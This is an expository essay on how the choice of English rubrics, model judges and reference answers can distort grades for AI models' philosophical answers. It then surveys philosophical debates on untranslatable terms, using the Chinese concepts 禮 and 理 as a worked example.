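# The language of grading and untranslatable concepts in AI philosophy

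## How an AI's philosophical answer is graded, and where language enters

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a good deal of philosophy. They explain Kant to students, advise on moral dilemmas and criticize arguments. Researchers and developers grade this writing to compare models, and they usually do it in English. The scoring criteria are in English, and so is most of what a grader writes before giving a mark. The *evaluation language* is the language, or mix of languages, used for grading.

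The choice of grading language hardly matters in arithmetic, since 17 is prime in every language. It matters more in philosophy, where some central terms have no single English equivalent. The Chinese word *li* covers ritual, courtesy and the norms of proper conduct. Sanskrit *dharma* can mean duty, law or teaching, depending on context. Martin Heidegger gave the ordinary German word *Dasein*, "existence", a technical sense. *Ubuntu*, from the languages of southern Africa, names an ideal of being a person through other people. An answer that depends on one of these words may lose marks because its reasoning is poor or because the English criteria do not cover what it claims, and a reader cannot tell which from the mark alone.

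### Grading without an answer key

Most philosophical questions have no agreed answers to grade against. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe a class of "conceptual" questions for which nobody has an accessible true answer or an accepted method of finding one, although argument still brings progress. They therefore grade arguments rather than conclusions. For example, although nobody can mark utilitarianism itself right or wrong, a reader can judge that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the author has already limited the theory to finite cases.

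Human experts graded 951 critiques by hand, scoring each for strength, correctness, clarity and a few other qualities. One critique concerned an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because a report of what someone believes is a factual claim, whatever the belief is about. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. All of this grading was in English, so a bad grade doesn't necessarily come from a language difference.

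Rating even a short critique took the experts five to fifteen minutes, so researchers who want thousands of grades use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. They usually give it a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and the judge marks each one as met or not met. An answer earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one. Its score is the total weight it earns divided by the total available.

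To test how well model judges apply such a list, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Two experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (a measure that corrects for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). The best model judge scored 77.5 out of 100 against the human verdicts on its weakest category, and the researchers chose one that scored 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost. To check that the rubrics did not favour one side of a dilemma, they also compared good expert essays for opposite conclusions, which scored 0.53 and 0.55.

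These checks are sensible, but they test only how the judge applies the criteria and whether the criteria lean towards one conclusion. *MoReBench* leaves open whether the criteria suit an answer from another philosophical tradition. About 83% of its experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. A companion set tests reasoning within the moral theories of Kant, Bentham, Aristotle, Scanlon and Gauthier, none of which is Asian or African.

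Some graders also compare the answer with a sample, called a *reference answer*, which can affect the grade more than the choice of judge does. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found in an exam-grading experiment that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores once the judges had a rubric, and that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. Without the rubric, scores were higher and the judges disagreed more. The figure may not transfer to philosophy, where questions mostly have no official answer. If it does, whoever writes the reference answer influences the grade more than whoever picks the judge, and also chooses the language the reference answer is written in.

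### Following one answer through

Suppose someone asks a model, in Chinese, whether a daughter who no longer feels grief should still complete the mourning rites for her father. The model replies, also in Chinese: "She should. Practising *li* shapes her feeling rather than expressing one she already has, and it keeps her in right relation to the rest of the family."

The first choice is the language of the question. An English version might have said "funeral customs", which makes the rites sound optional. The next choices are the language of the answer and whether the grader reads it in Chinese or in translation. Translating *li* as "ritual" is not wrong, but the word suggests empty formality to many English readers.

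The reference answer, let us say, comes from an ethicist writing in English, who treats the case as a conflict between respect for the dead and honesty about one's feelings. Four criteria follow from it, also in English:

- considers the effect on the rest of the family (+2)
- distinguishes sincere mourning from mere convention (+3)
- considers the daughter's right to decide for herself (+2)
- gives a clear recommendation (+1)

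The judge's instructions are in English too, and so is its *reasoning language*, the language in which it writes out its thoughts before giving a verdict. As it reasons, it may paraphrase *li* as "social convention" and then grade the paraphrase. The last place language enters is inside the judge, where text becomes long lists of numbers. Nobody sets a language there directly. It depends on training, and a model that learned mostly from English may represent a Chinese word with numbers close to those for an English word.

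The answer meets the first and last criteria and earns 3 points of 8, or 38%. If the second criterion were "explains how carrying out the rites bears on what the mourner feels", at the same weight, the same answer would earn 6 of 8.

The first rubric may have been fair. In the *Analects*, Confucius objects to mourning without grief, so a specialist in Chinese philosophy might well want the answer to mention sincerity, and might mark it down if it didn't.

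Graders can also keep most of these choices in one language. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tests 21 models on Brazilian university entrance exams. Sabiá-4, a Portuguese-native model, broke the official answers down into criteria that a judge can check one by one, then judged the models' answers against them. Sabiá-4 was also one of the models tested, a circularity that the researchers acknowledge.

### Four reasons for a lower score

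A model's Chinese answers may score lower than its English ones over many questions for several reasons. The answers may be worse, because a model with less practice in a language can reason less well in it. A translation may contain an error. There may be a *concept mismatch*, where words that correctly translate each other express different concepts. Or the grader may be biased and mark Chinese text down regardless of its content. Each explanation predicts a different result when a tester changes one part of the set-up.

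| Possible cause | What the tester does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is worse | Specialists who read Chinese grade the original blind, using Chinese criteria | They mark it low as well |
| The translation is wrong | A bilingual reader corrects the translation and leaves the criteria alone | The score recovers, and the reader can point to the error |
| The concepts do not match | The translation stays as it is, once bilingual readers have accepted it; the tester adds a *gloss* (a short explanation beside the original term) or rewrites the criterion | The score recovers only now |
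| The grader is biased | The grader marks the same argument in both languages, with no disputed terms in it | The scores differ although bilingual readers find the two texts equivalent |

Mismatch and bias are the hardest pair to tell apart. If a model judge always reads *li* as etiquette, either the judge or the rubric could be at fault. One way to decide is to give the unchanged rubric to a careful bilingual philosopher. If the philosopher, like the judge, has to answer "no" to the criterion about sincere mourning, the criterion is at fault. If the philosopher answers "yes", the judge has misread the text.

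The test for bias is easier to start with because it needs no experts in Confucianism, and experiments have found that some model judges' verdicts do change with the language. The test for a worse answer is harder because it relies on agreement among specialists, who agree only up to a point. Cooper and colleagues report that four experts gave one critique of an argument about voting systems strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, though their overall ratings were close. A gap on a single answer is therefore weak evidence. The causes can also overlap, since a weak answer can also be badly translated.

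### Two rubrics from 2026

In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) trained small language models to answer everyday questions as a Stoic philosopher would. They had Claude Opus 4.6 draft a rubric from the entry on Stoicism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard English-language reference work, then reviewed and edited the draft. The rubric has eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Six cover doctrine, such as virtue as the highest good, indifference to wealth and reputation, and duty to humanity at large, and two cover Stoic vocabulary and style.

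English enters at nearly every stage. Seneca wrote in Latin and Epictetus's teaching survives in Greek, but the training passages came from modern English translations. The vocabulary criterion lists "virtue", "indifferent", "impression" and "assent" as recognisable Stoic terms, and the only Greek word among its examples is *logos*. This probably does little harm for Stoicism, because scholars writing in English settled on these translations long ago and the criterion also accepts clear equivalents. The harm would be greater for a tradition whose translators still disagree, because the judge would have to decide what counts as an equivalent.

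Three model judges graded every answer three times. Out of 40 points, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 29.3, GPT-5.4 gave 25.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 20.0, although the three largely agreed on which models were better. Because the judges' averages differed by about nine points on the same English answers, an absolute score means little on its own.

All sixteen versions of the models scored below 2.2 out of 5 on duty to humanity. Khan and colleagues infer that small models lack the relevant knowledge, which may be true, but the criterion itself may also lower the scores. The question for which they print sample answers is about managing screen time, and sound Stoic advice on that need not mention humanity. An answer that leaves it out still loses points. Scoring a Stoic scholar's answers to the same hundred questions would help show whether the criterion is at fault. The researchers concede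 that their three judges may share a bias and that certifying philosophical fidelity would take human experts.

The other rubric study, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), reuses the *MoReBench* dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar suspected that models had scored poorly partly because of how the human experts had worded their criteria. They had 13 models write their own rubrics for 500 of the dilemmas. On a sample of 100, the rubrics of three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the human rubrics contained.

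The experts had originally been told to reward "what most good responses would include" and to avoid tying a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 then screened all 11,450 of the human criteria against that rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its rewrites. Together, the two models changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of the models being graded rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers. In a check on five of those models, scores on the unrevised criteria barely changed.

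This is strong evidence that a score depends on how someone phrased the criteria, even within one language. However, the rewriting also changed the meaning of at least one criterion. The original required the answer to explain that refusing medication leaves a therapist with an unclear path forward, while the new version required it to address the practical implications of refusing, which is broader and easier to meet.

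The prompt for the model-written rubrics also required criteria to be theory-neutral, "without naming or relying on explicit moral theories". This rule is useful because a Confucian answer should not have to sound like Kant to earn marks. But a criterion that gives credit for explaining what *li* does in the mourning case arguably relies on a moral theory, and it certainly favours one line of argument, so a writer who follows the instructions will probably omit it. The remaining vocabulary of stakeholders, considerations and trade-offs may be neutral between Kant and Bentham, but Zhu and Lazar did not test whether it is neutral between English and Chinese moral vocabulary. Their screening for generality also left out theory-neutrality.

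### What the graders have read

People who write rubrics draw on the philosophy they know, which for those trained in the English-speaking world is overwhelmingly philosophy in English. In *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017) counted 3,556 citations in 93 articles from twelve leading English-language journals. Of these citations, 97% were to work that first appeared in English, and 73% of the articles cited nothing else. The remaining citations were to works in ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian, with none to works in Chinese or Sanskrit. Among 2,166 citations of work published since 2000, only one was to a text not originally in English.

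The same pattern holds for editorial boards. Of 562 board members at fifteen such journals, 96% worked in majority-English-speaking countries. Among the hundred most-cited recent authors in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the source of the Stoic rubric, only Jürgen Habermas had spent most of his career outside those countries and written mainly in another language.

The sample consists of prestigious general journals, but specialists in Chinese or Indian thought often publish elsewhere. Citations also don't directly measure what a language model has learned. Schwitzgebel and colleagues take no position on whether the dominance of English is bad, and they allow that the benefits of a common language may outweigh the drawbacks.

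Their comparison with other languages is more relevant to choosing graders. In leading Chinese-language journals, excluding those on the history of Chinese philosophy, 44% of citations were to works originally in English and 32% to works in Chinese. Spanish-language journals cited English works more than twice as often as Spanish ones. So a philosopher in Nanjing applying an English rubric has probably read some of the literature behind it, but a philosopher in Ohio grading an answer about *li* may have read nothing written in Chinese, even in translation.

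## What it means to call a philosophical term untranslatable

Reading Confucius in translation would help the philosopher in Ohio only if the translation keeps what matters about *li*. Some philosophers and translators call certain words untranslatable because they doubt that any translation can do this. They may be making the strong claim that no translation is possible, in which case nobody could fairly grade an answer about *li* in English, however carefully they wrote the criteria. Or they may be making the weak claim that every translation loses something, in which case fair grading in English may still be possible if the loss is small or someone makes up for it.

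### Impossible, or impossible without loss

In *The Untranslatable in Philosophy*, Duncan Large explains that anyone who makes the strong claim that a term is untranslatable has to establish that no attempt so far counts as a translation and that no future attempt could. Large, who has translated Nietzsche, thinks translators mostly use the word when they have given up. They move from "I can't translate this" to "This is untranslatable", and so treat their own failure as a fact about the text.

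Large quotes the philosopher John Sallis on poetry in support of the weak claim. Sallis argues that nobody can rule out in advance that some version of a poem will count as a translation, so people who call poetry untranslatable can only mean that it loses something in translation. Large accepts this and compares "untranslatable" to "unbelievable", which people use for emphasis and rarely mean literally.

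One of Large's examples is Nietzsche's *Übermensch*. The earliest English translators wrote "superman", which stopped being an option once people associated the word with the comic-book hero. "Overman" was popular for a while, and some translators kept the German. The Stanford edition of Nietzsche, which Large helps to edit, settled on "the superhuman" after long discussions. Its fourteen translators must use the agreed terms or explain in a note why they haven't. None of these choices is perfect, but each is a translation, and "superman" became a worse one because English changed.

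Philosophers have also often translated their own work. Thomas Hobbes put *Leviathan* into Latin, and Hannah Arendt put *The Human Condition* into German. Even Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that a reader has to learn a foreign language to understand its concepts, translated his essay on colours into Latin.

The linguist Roman Jakobson went further in a 1959 essay that Large quotes at length. He dismissed the "dogma of untranslatability" and claimed that "all cognitive experience and its classification is conveyable in any existing language". Where a language lacks a word, its speakers can borrow one, translate the foreign word piece by piece, coin a new word, extend the meaning of an old one or use a longer description. An English writer could therefore keep *li* as a loanword, write "ritual propriety", or explain in a sentence what the practice is for.

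Jakobson's claim covers only "cognitive" content, roughly the information that a text conveys. In the same essay he called poetry untranslatable by definition. Juliane House, another scholar whom Large discusses, adds connotation and dialect to the exceptions. The content of philosophy is mostly, but not entirely, cognitive. The word "ritual", for example, suggests empty formality, and this connotation may affect how a reader judges an argument. Jakobson's remedies work here, because a writer can say in English that no empty formality is meant, but they take extra words.

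The translation theorist Antoine Berman, also quoted by Large, distinguishes between translating single terms and translating whole works. A term may have no counterpart in the other language, but the translator of a whole work can borrow a word, coin one or compensate elsewhere in the text. An answer may therefore be translatable even if it contains an untranslatable word. A grader can follow such an answer by reading all of it in a good translation, but may fail to if they rely on a one-word equivalent in a criterion.

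### Words that translators keep retranslating

The French philosopher Barbara Cassin spent more than fifteen years working with about 150 colleagues on the *Dictionary of Untranslatables*, which appeared in French in 2004 and in English ten years later. She defines an untranslatable as "what one keeps on (not) translating". In an interview with Cailloce (2015), in *Linguistic Diversity*, she explained that people translate such a word constantly, but badly, so someone has to try again. This definition is consistent with translating the dictionary itself, which has since appeared in several languages.

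One of Cassin's examples is the English word "mind", which does not mean quite the same thing as the German *Geist* or the French *esprit*. Another is the Russian *pravda*. Translators usually render it as "truth", but she says that it primarily means "justice", and that Russian has another word, *istina*, for the conformity and accuracy that the French *vérité* suggests.

This version of the weak claim has a practical advantage, since anyone can observe repeated retranslation. But retranslation is imperfect evidence, because translators also replace each other's work for reasons of taste, or because their own language has changed, as with "superman". A larger problem is that the definition covers too much. Cassin tells Cailloce that even greetings differ. The French *bonjour* means "good day", the Greek *khaire* means "rejoice" and the Hebrew *shalom* means "peace". By that standard nearly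 every word is untranslatable, and the label no longer separates out the words that cause trouble in grading. Translating *shalom* as "hello" is unlikely to make a philosophical argument fail, and a grader needs to know which differences do affect an argument.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

The best-known attack on the strong claim comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His target is the view that different peoples or periods organise experience through different *conceptual schemes*, systems of categories so unlike one another that a belief held in one has no counterpart in another. He deals with total failure of translation before turning to partial failure. The argument about total failure runs as follows:

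1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, their languages do not translate into each other.
2. To make sense of a wholly untranslatable language, we would need a way to recognise it as a language without translating it.
3. The available suggestions are that a language *organises* the world or our experience, or that it *fits* them.
4. Only a collection of separate things can be organised, and a language that organised the things we know would be much like ours.
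5. A set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply a set of true sentences. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
7. So the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

Davidson illustrates step 4 with a closet. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. The idea of "organising reality" is bewildering in the same way if no objects have been identified yet.

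Step 6 rests on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. An acceptable theory of truth for German has to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half is an English translation of the German sentence. If nobody could translate a language, an English speaker couldn't write the second half for its sentences, and would have no way to say what made them true.

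Davidson considers the objection that translation could fail by degrees. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians to translate Plutonian, even if Plutonian is too remote from English to translate directly. He replies that we would know a Saturnian was translating Plutonian only from our translation of what the Saturnian told us, and that we would then have reason to doubt that translation.

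Davidson's case against partial failure of translation starts from an everyday misunderstanding. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but their rear masts stand in different places. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the mast is. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. You decide whether you differ in belief or in meaning by asking which explanation makes better sense of him overall.

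To work out what speakers of an unknown language mean, an interpreter must know roughly what they believe, but finding out what they believe requires knowing what they mean. Davidson starts by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, a policy philosophers call *charity*. He thinks interpretation could not begin without it. Some disagreements will remain, and no general principle determines whether a given one is a difference of concepts or of beliefs. He concludes that partial failure of translation, like total failure, gives no clear meaning to the idea of different conceptual schemes. He also declines to conclude that all humans share one scheme, because we can make sense of schemes being the same only if we can make sense of their being different.

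In the mourning case, suppose a grader takes *li* to mean "ritual" and reads the answer as claiming that ritual can shape a feeling the daughter has lost. The writer may have a surprising belief about ritual, or "ritual" may be the wrong translation. A grader who assumes the belief is surprising will look for a supporting argument and may deduct marks if there is none, while one who suspects the translation will look for a better one. Davidson's argument implies that the grader can't tell which is right from the sentence alone and has to consider how well each reading fits the rest of what the writer says.

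None of this counts against the weak claim. Davidson accepts that a language may have a simple word for which another language has no equivalent. He says that such breakdowns are clear when they are "local enough", because the successful translation around them makes the failure intelligible. The difficulty with *li* is local in this sense, since translators have no special trouble with the words for the daughter, the father or the funeral.

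### Understanding a word without translating it

Several critics think Davidson's argument relies too heavily on translation. Howard Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) answers both Davidson and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had written that it is "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Putnam thought that if we can describe them in English, we can translate them.

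Sankey replies that Putnam confuses English as a whole with one part of it. Putnam's targets, the historians and philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, claimed only that the special vocabulary of one theory doesn't translate into that of another. A historian can explain the old physical notion of *impetus* in ordinary English and then show that nobody can define it from the principles of Newtonian mechanics. This isn't a contradiction, because the explanation isn't restricted to the language of Newtonian mechanics. Kuhn limited the claim further, to small groups of terms that are defined in terms of one another.

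The same distinction applies to rubrics, which also use only a small part of English. A list of criteria may contain little moral vocabulary beyond "stakeholder", "autonomy" and "convention". *Li* may have no definition in those words, even though a page of ordinary English explains it well. A poor score could show at most that those particular criteria don't express the answer, not that English can't.

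Sankey also denies that understanding requires translation. Bilingual people do not translate in their heads as they talk. Children learn a first language without having another to translate it into. And if people had to translate a foreign language before they could understand it, nobody could have made the first translation. So someone could learn an untranslatable expression directly, know what it means, and recognise that their own language has no equivalent. That undermines step 2 of Davidson's argument, since learning a language would be a way to recognise it as a language without translating it.

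Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish moral philosopher, made such a bilingual person central to his reply to Davidson. *More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) recounts his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish call one place *Doire Colmcille*, St Columba's oak grove, a name that ties it to a saint and to the year 546. The English call it Londonderry, and anyone who uses that name takes for granted that the settlement and its English name are legitimate. Both names refer to the same place, but in MacIntyre's view neither translates the other. The person who lives in both communities can see this, while a settler with a word list would replace one name with the other.

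MacIntyre describes some people as having a *second first language*, one they have learned as a child learns, by taking part. Samuel Cooper's master's thesis, *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (2015), contrasts this with relying on a traveller's phrasebook, which matches sentence to sentence and is good enough for finding a taxi. People with a second first language get the jokes, and they can use an old word in a new way that other speakers accept. Because they can do this in both languages, they can notice when a proposed equivalent works in one sentence but fails in the next.

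The philosopher John Haldane doubted that this answers Davidson. As Cooper reports the objection, either the foreign speakers are talking about recognisably the same things as us, so nothing is incommensurable, or we can't match their words to ours at all and have no reason to think they mean anything. Haldane also noted that MacIntyre describes alien cultures informatively and at length.

MacIntyre answered that each language has its own standards for a good translation. A version that satisfies English readers, even with a gloss, may not satisfy speakers of the original language. Cooper is unconvinced, because two sets of standards must share at least some basic logic for anyone to recognise both as standards. But he points out that MacIntyre nearly always explains how someone could overcome a failure of translation. People skilled enough in both traditions can extend one language to express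 what previously only the other could. In MacIntyre's view, Thomas Aquinas did this for the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine. On this account, a term is untranslatable only into a particular language as it stands at a particular time.

On this reading, MacIntyre and Davidson hold similar views. MacIntyre has good reason to trust the bilingual who says that "Londonderry" fails to translate *Doire Colmcille*. But the bilingual can also explain the failure to an English speaker, as MacIntyre does in English, so the example supports only the weak claim. A follower of Davidson could add that the two communities may share a concept of the place and differ in their beliefs about who is entitled to it, which the bilingual's testimony doesn't rule out. Whether they differ in concepts or in beliefs makes little difference to a grader, because swapping the names would misrepresent the speaker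 in both cases.

MacIntyre also worried about languages into which everything translates easily. A modern English speaker can describe both the settlers' position, using a concept of rights, and the Irish position, using a concept of sacred places. MacIntyre thought that such a language can do this because it presupposes very little, and that its speakers therefore share too little to settle serious disagreements. Corfield compares it with set theory, into which mathematicians can translate almost any proof. The translation lets them check whether the proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Theory-neutral criteria like those Zhu and Lazar required may have a similar weakness. A judge could use them to confirm that an answer about *li* is clear and considers the family, but learn little about whether it is good Confucian reasoning.

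### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, made an argument that people sometimes use to support claims of untranslatability, but his thesis is different. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when a rabbit is there and disagrees when none is.

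So far the evidence fits "rabbit", but it also fits "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts and at a stage of its life. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the translation. The linguist must first translate the local word for "same", and a rival who prefers "rabbit stage" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as". With enough adjustments elsewhere, both translation manuals fit everything the speakers say or would say.

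Quine concluded that no further fact makes one manual right and the other wrong. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. He argued that the speakers' behaviour does not force a linguist to write "rabbit", even if a sensible linguist would.

Quine's case involves too many acceptable translations, whereas an untranslatable term has no acceptable one-word translation. No local speaker could prove the linguist who wrote "rabbit stage" wrong, because that translation manual predicts the same behaviour as one that uses "rabbit". Bilingual readers, however, do object to "ritual" for *li* in particular sentences, and can say which conclusion it wrongly suggests. Quine's argument also applies to every word, even between speakers of the same language, so it can't explain why some philosophical terms cause more trouble than others. His case also differs from that of a word with several senses,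 where the context usually shows which translation is right.

### The objection from translation scholars

Translation scholars have complained that talk of untranslatable words misrepresents their subject. The most prominent is Lawrence Venuti, whose *Hijacking Translation* criticizes Cassin's dictionary and the work of Emily Apter, a professor of comparative literature who led the editing of its English version. Venuti objects to what he calls an *instrumental* model, which treats a translation as an attempt to carry over something unchanging in the original, usually its meaning. He argues that translators always interpret the text and vary it to suit their readers.

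Venuti argues that anyone who calls a translation a mistranslation assumes the original has a fixed meaning that the translator missed. In his view, the critic has supplied that meaning and is setting one interpretation against another without admitting it. He finds this in Cassin's search for revealing mistranslations, and more plainly in Apter's *Against World Literature* (2013), which describes the untranslatable as "an incorruptible or intransigent nub of meaning". Venuti thinks this nub is Apter's own reading, which she can then use to judge other translations.

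Scholars who responded to a summary of his essay mostly sided with him. Luise von Flotow wrote that studies of real translations show there is no such nub of meaning. Thomas Beebee defended Cassin in part. A typical entry in her dictionary starts from a word in one language, such as the German *Bild*, and lists partial equivalents in others, such as the French *image*. Beebee saw both translatability and untranslatability in such entries. He thought it unfair to reduce the book to a hunt for mistakes, although he blamed Cassin's choice of title for some of the confusion. Someone who worked on the dictionary, writing in New Alphabet School's *Theorizing in Untranslatables*, says the team chose "the Untranslatable" partly because it is bad English, hoping its oddness would make readers rethink philosophy through translation.

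Others would keep the word because it is useful to readers and translators. Taylor (2022), in *Untranslatability*, argues that it can be as useful in translation studies as in comparative literature, especially for research and teaching in literary theory. Large agrees with most other translators that the strong claim is unworkable, but wants to keep the idea as a provocation, so that translators don't become complacent about differences they have smoothed over.

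These replies justify an interest in untranslatable words better than they answer Venuti's point about error, which is important for grading. A reference answer that renders *li* as "ritual" contains an interpretation, and so does a specialist's correction of it. A judge who marks down an answer because its use of the term departs from the reference is preferring one interpretation to another, and whoever writes the rubric ought to acknowledge this. But Venuti's argument doesn't make all interpretations equally good, because readers can still test whether an interpretation makes sense of the passages where the word occurs. When informed readers still disagree after doing so, a fair rubric will accept more than one reading.

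### A working definition

The weak claim holds despite all of these arguments, and a definition for grading can be narrower than Cassin's. From here on, an *untranslatable term* is one that no single word in the other language can replace without changing which inferences hold, though a longer explanation may still be possible. The inferences are those that competent readers of the original would draw, which allows for the kind of disagreement Venuti describes.

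Suppose a villager in a Russian story demands *pravda* from a judge. If Cassin is right about the word, the reader may infer that the villager wants justice. An English reader who sees "truth" will infer only that he wants the facts, and one who sees "justice" will miss the connection with truth. The gloss "*pravda*, truth that includes doing right by people" lets the English reader understand both the demand for justice and its connection with truth. In a sentence about telling the truth at dinner, plain "truth" would probably do, so the same word can be untranslatable in one argument and easy to translate in another.

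The limit of one word is somewhat arbitrary, but it suits grading, where criteria are short and judges paraphrase. Under this limit, a term can also stop being untranslatable, since English could one day absorb *li* as it has absorbed "karma". The definition covers only single terms, although the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that whole philosophical problems can depend on a language. It also leaves open whether an explanation will succeed, since there may sometimes be nothing to explain, as Rudolf Carnap thought of some of Heidegger's sentences.

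If English can explain a term that it has no single word for, the harm that English grading does to an answer depends on whether the answer may explain the term and whether the grader uses the explanation. A strict word limit can rule the explanation out, and so can translation software that replaces every *li* with "ritual" before the grader sees the text. An answer that does explain its term may also score lower if the explanation earns no credit under the rubric and takes space from content that would.

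In the answer about the daughter, *li* is explained as something that shapes what she feels. A judge who reduces this to social convention has read the explanation without using it, so allowing longer answers wouldn't help. A tester can check for this fault by replacing only the explanation with the claim that *li* is etiquette and that skipping the rites would embarrass the family. If the rubric has a criterion on how the rites bear on the mourner's feelings, the mark for it should fall. If the mark stays the same, the judge was not using the explanation. Someone who knows no Chinese can run this test, but only a reader of Chinese can confirm that the original explanation was better.

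## Li, one spelling for two Chinese concepts

In the mourning example, *li* stood for 禮, the Chinese word for ritual and proper conduct. Chinese philosophy has a second central term, 理, meaning something like the pattern or principle of things. Each is spelled *lǐ* in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. Chinese readers can tell them apart by their characters. The left side of 禮 is a sign found in words for spirits and sacrifices, and the left side of 理 is the sign for jade.

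Such clashes are common. Chinese has about 400 distinct syllables, or 1,600 with tones, according to Henry Rosemont's original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015). One modern dictionary of some 5,000 characters has 81 pronounced *yi*.

English writers often leave out tone marks, which adds a third *li*, 利 (*lì*, "benefit"). Chad Hansen and David Wong, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in 2025, contrast two rival moral positions in ancient China, 禮義 (*lǐyì*, "ritual morality") and 利義 (*lìyì*, "benefit morality", close to utilitarianism). Without tone marks both become *liyi*, so a grader can't tell which position an answer is defending.

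### Rites, propriety, etiquette

James Legge translated 禮 with several English words in his version of the *Record of Rites*, an ancient Confucian collection on ceremony and conduct, published in *The Sacred Books of China* (1885). His chapter titles, as given in Chinese Notes' *The Book of Rites*, include "Rules of Propriety", "Ceremonial Usages" and "Rites in the Formation of Character". He also varied the word within a passage. In his version on the Chinese Text Project, an online library of early Chinese texts, mountain people who offered fish and turtles in their "rites" would not know the nature of those "usages". The Chinese has 禮 both times, but an English reader could easily think "usages" refers to something else.

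Each translation adds its own connotations. "Propriety" suggests respectable behaviour and the avoidance of scandal. "Ritual", which Eric Hutton chose for his 2014 translation of the *Xunzi*, suggests empty formality. Confucius rejects such formality in the *Analects*, where serving one's parents must express respect as well as provide for them. Rosemont and the philosopher Roger Ames combined the two words as "ritual propriety" in their translation of the *Analects*.

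"Etiquette" is the narrowest common translation of 禮. It fits the greetings and shared meals that 禮 covers, but not the funerals, and it makes the subject sound trivial. Immanuel Kant told his geography students that Confucius taught nothing but manners for the elite. A judge who paraphrases 禮 as etiquette is likely to conclude, similarly, that an answer relying on 禮 is only about manners.

### Principle, pattern, coherence

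An early Chinese dictionary defines 理 as working jade, which a carver does by following the veins in the stone. Zhu Xi, the most influential Confucian of the twelfth century, held that everything has its 理, which explains both what the thing is and how it ought to be.

Wing-tsit Chan's *Source Book in Chinese Philosophy* (1963), which generations of English-speaking students used, translates 理 as "principle". This keeps the idea that 理 can guide action, but it also suggests a general statement that someone could write down and apply to cases, like a principle in Kant and unlike the veins in a piece of jade. The word may be more misleading for early texts than for Zhu Xi, because Hansen and Wong include laws and principles among the concepts that Buddhism brought to China, several centuries after the classical period.

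Stephen Angle and Justin Tiwald write "Pattern", with a capital, in *Neo-Confucianism* (2017). Their word is closer to the jade, but in English a pattern need not be good, since a burglar's habits also form one. "Coherence", which Willard Peterson proposed in 1986 and Brook Ziporyn has also used, conveys how things fit together. But English speakers mostly use it for arguments, so an answer that calls a family's conduct "coherent" may seem to praise its logic.

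### One sentence in four versions

The *Record of Rites* and the *Xunzi*, a collection named after a Confucian of the third century BCE, share a sentence that defines one *li* through the other: 禮也者,理之不可易者也. The first three characters introduce 禮 as the topic, and the rest define it as the 理 that cannot be altered. An answer that quotes this sentence could reach a grader in any of the following forms. The two English versions simply combine the renderings above.

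| What the grader sees | What the grader can infer | What is lost or added |
|---|---|---|
| 禮也者,理之不可易者也 | 禮 draws its authority from 理, which is something else | Nothing, for a grader who reads classical Chinese |
| *Li* is the *li* that cannot be altered | Very little | The definition looks circular |
| Propriety is the principle that cannot be altered | A general rule lies behind correct conduct, and someone could state it and apply it to a new case | The physical performance of rites drops out |
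| Ritual is the pattern that cannot be altered | Rites place people in a fixed order, which a person can learn by taking part | The reason why anyone ought to keep to the order drops out |

Suppose the rubric includes "identifies the moral principle behind the recommendation". A judge who reads the "principle" version will probably mark this as met, and one who reads the "pattern" version may not, although both are grading the same Chinese sentence. A judge who reads only *li* may also deduct marks for circular reasoning. Another chapter of the *Record* has an even shorter definition, 禮也者,理也, which in bare pinyin becomes "*Li* is *li*".

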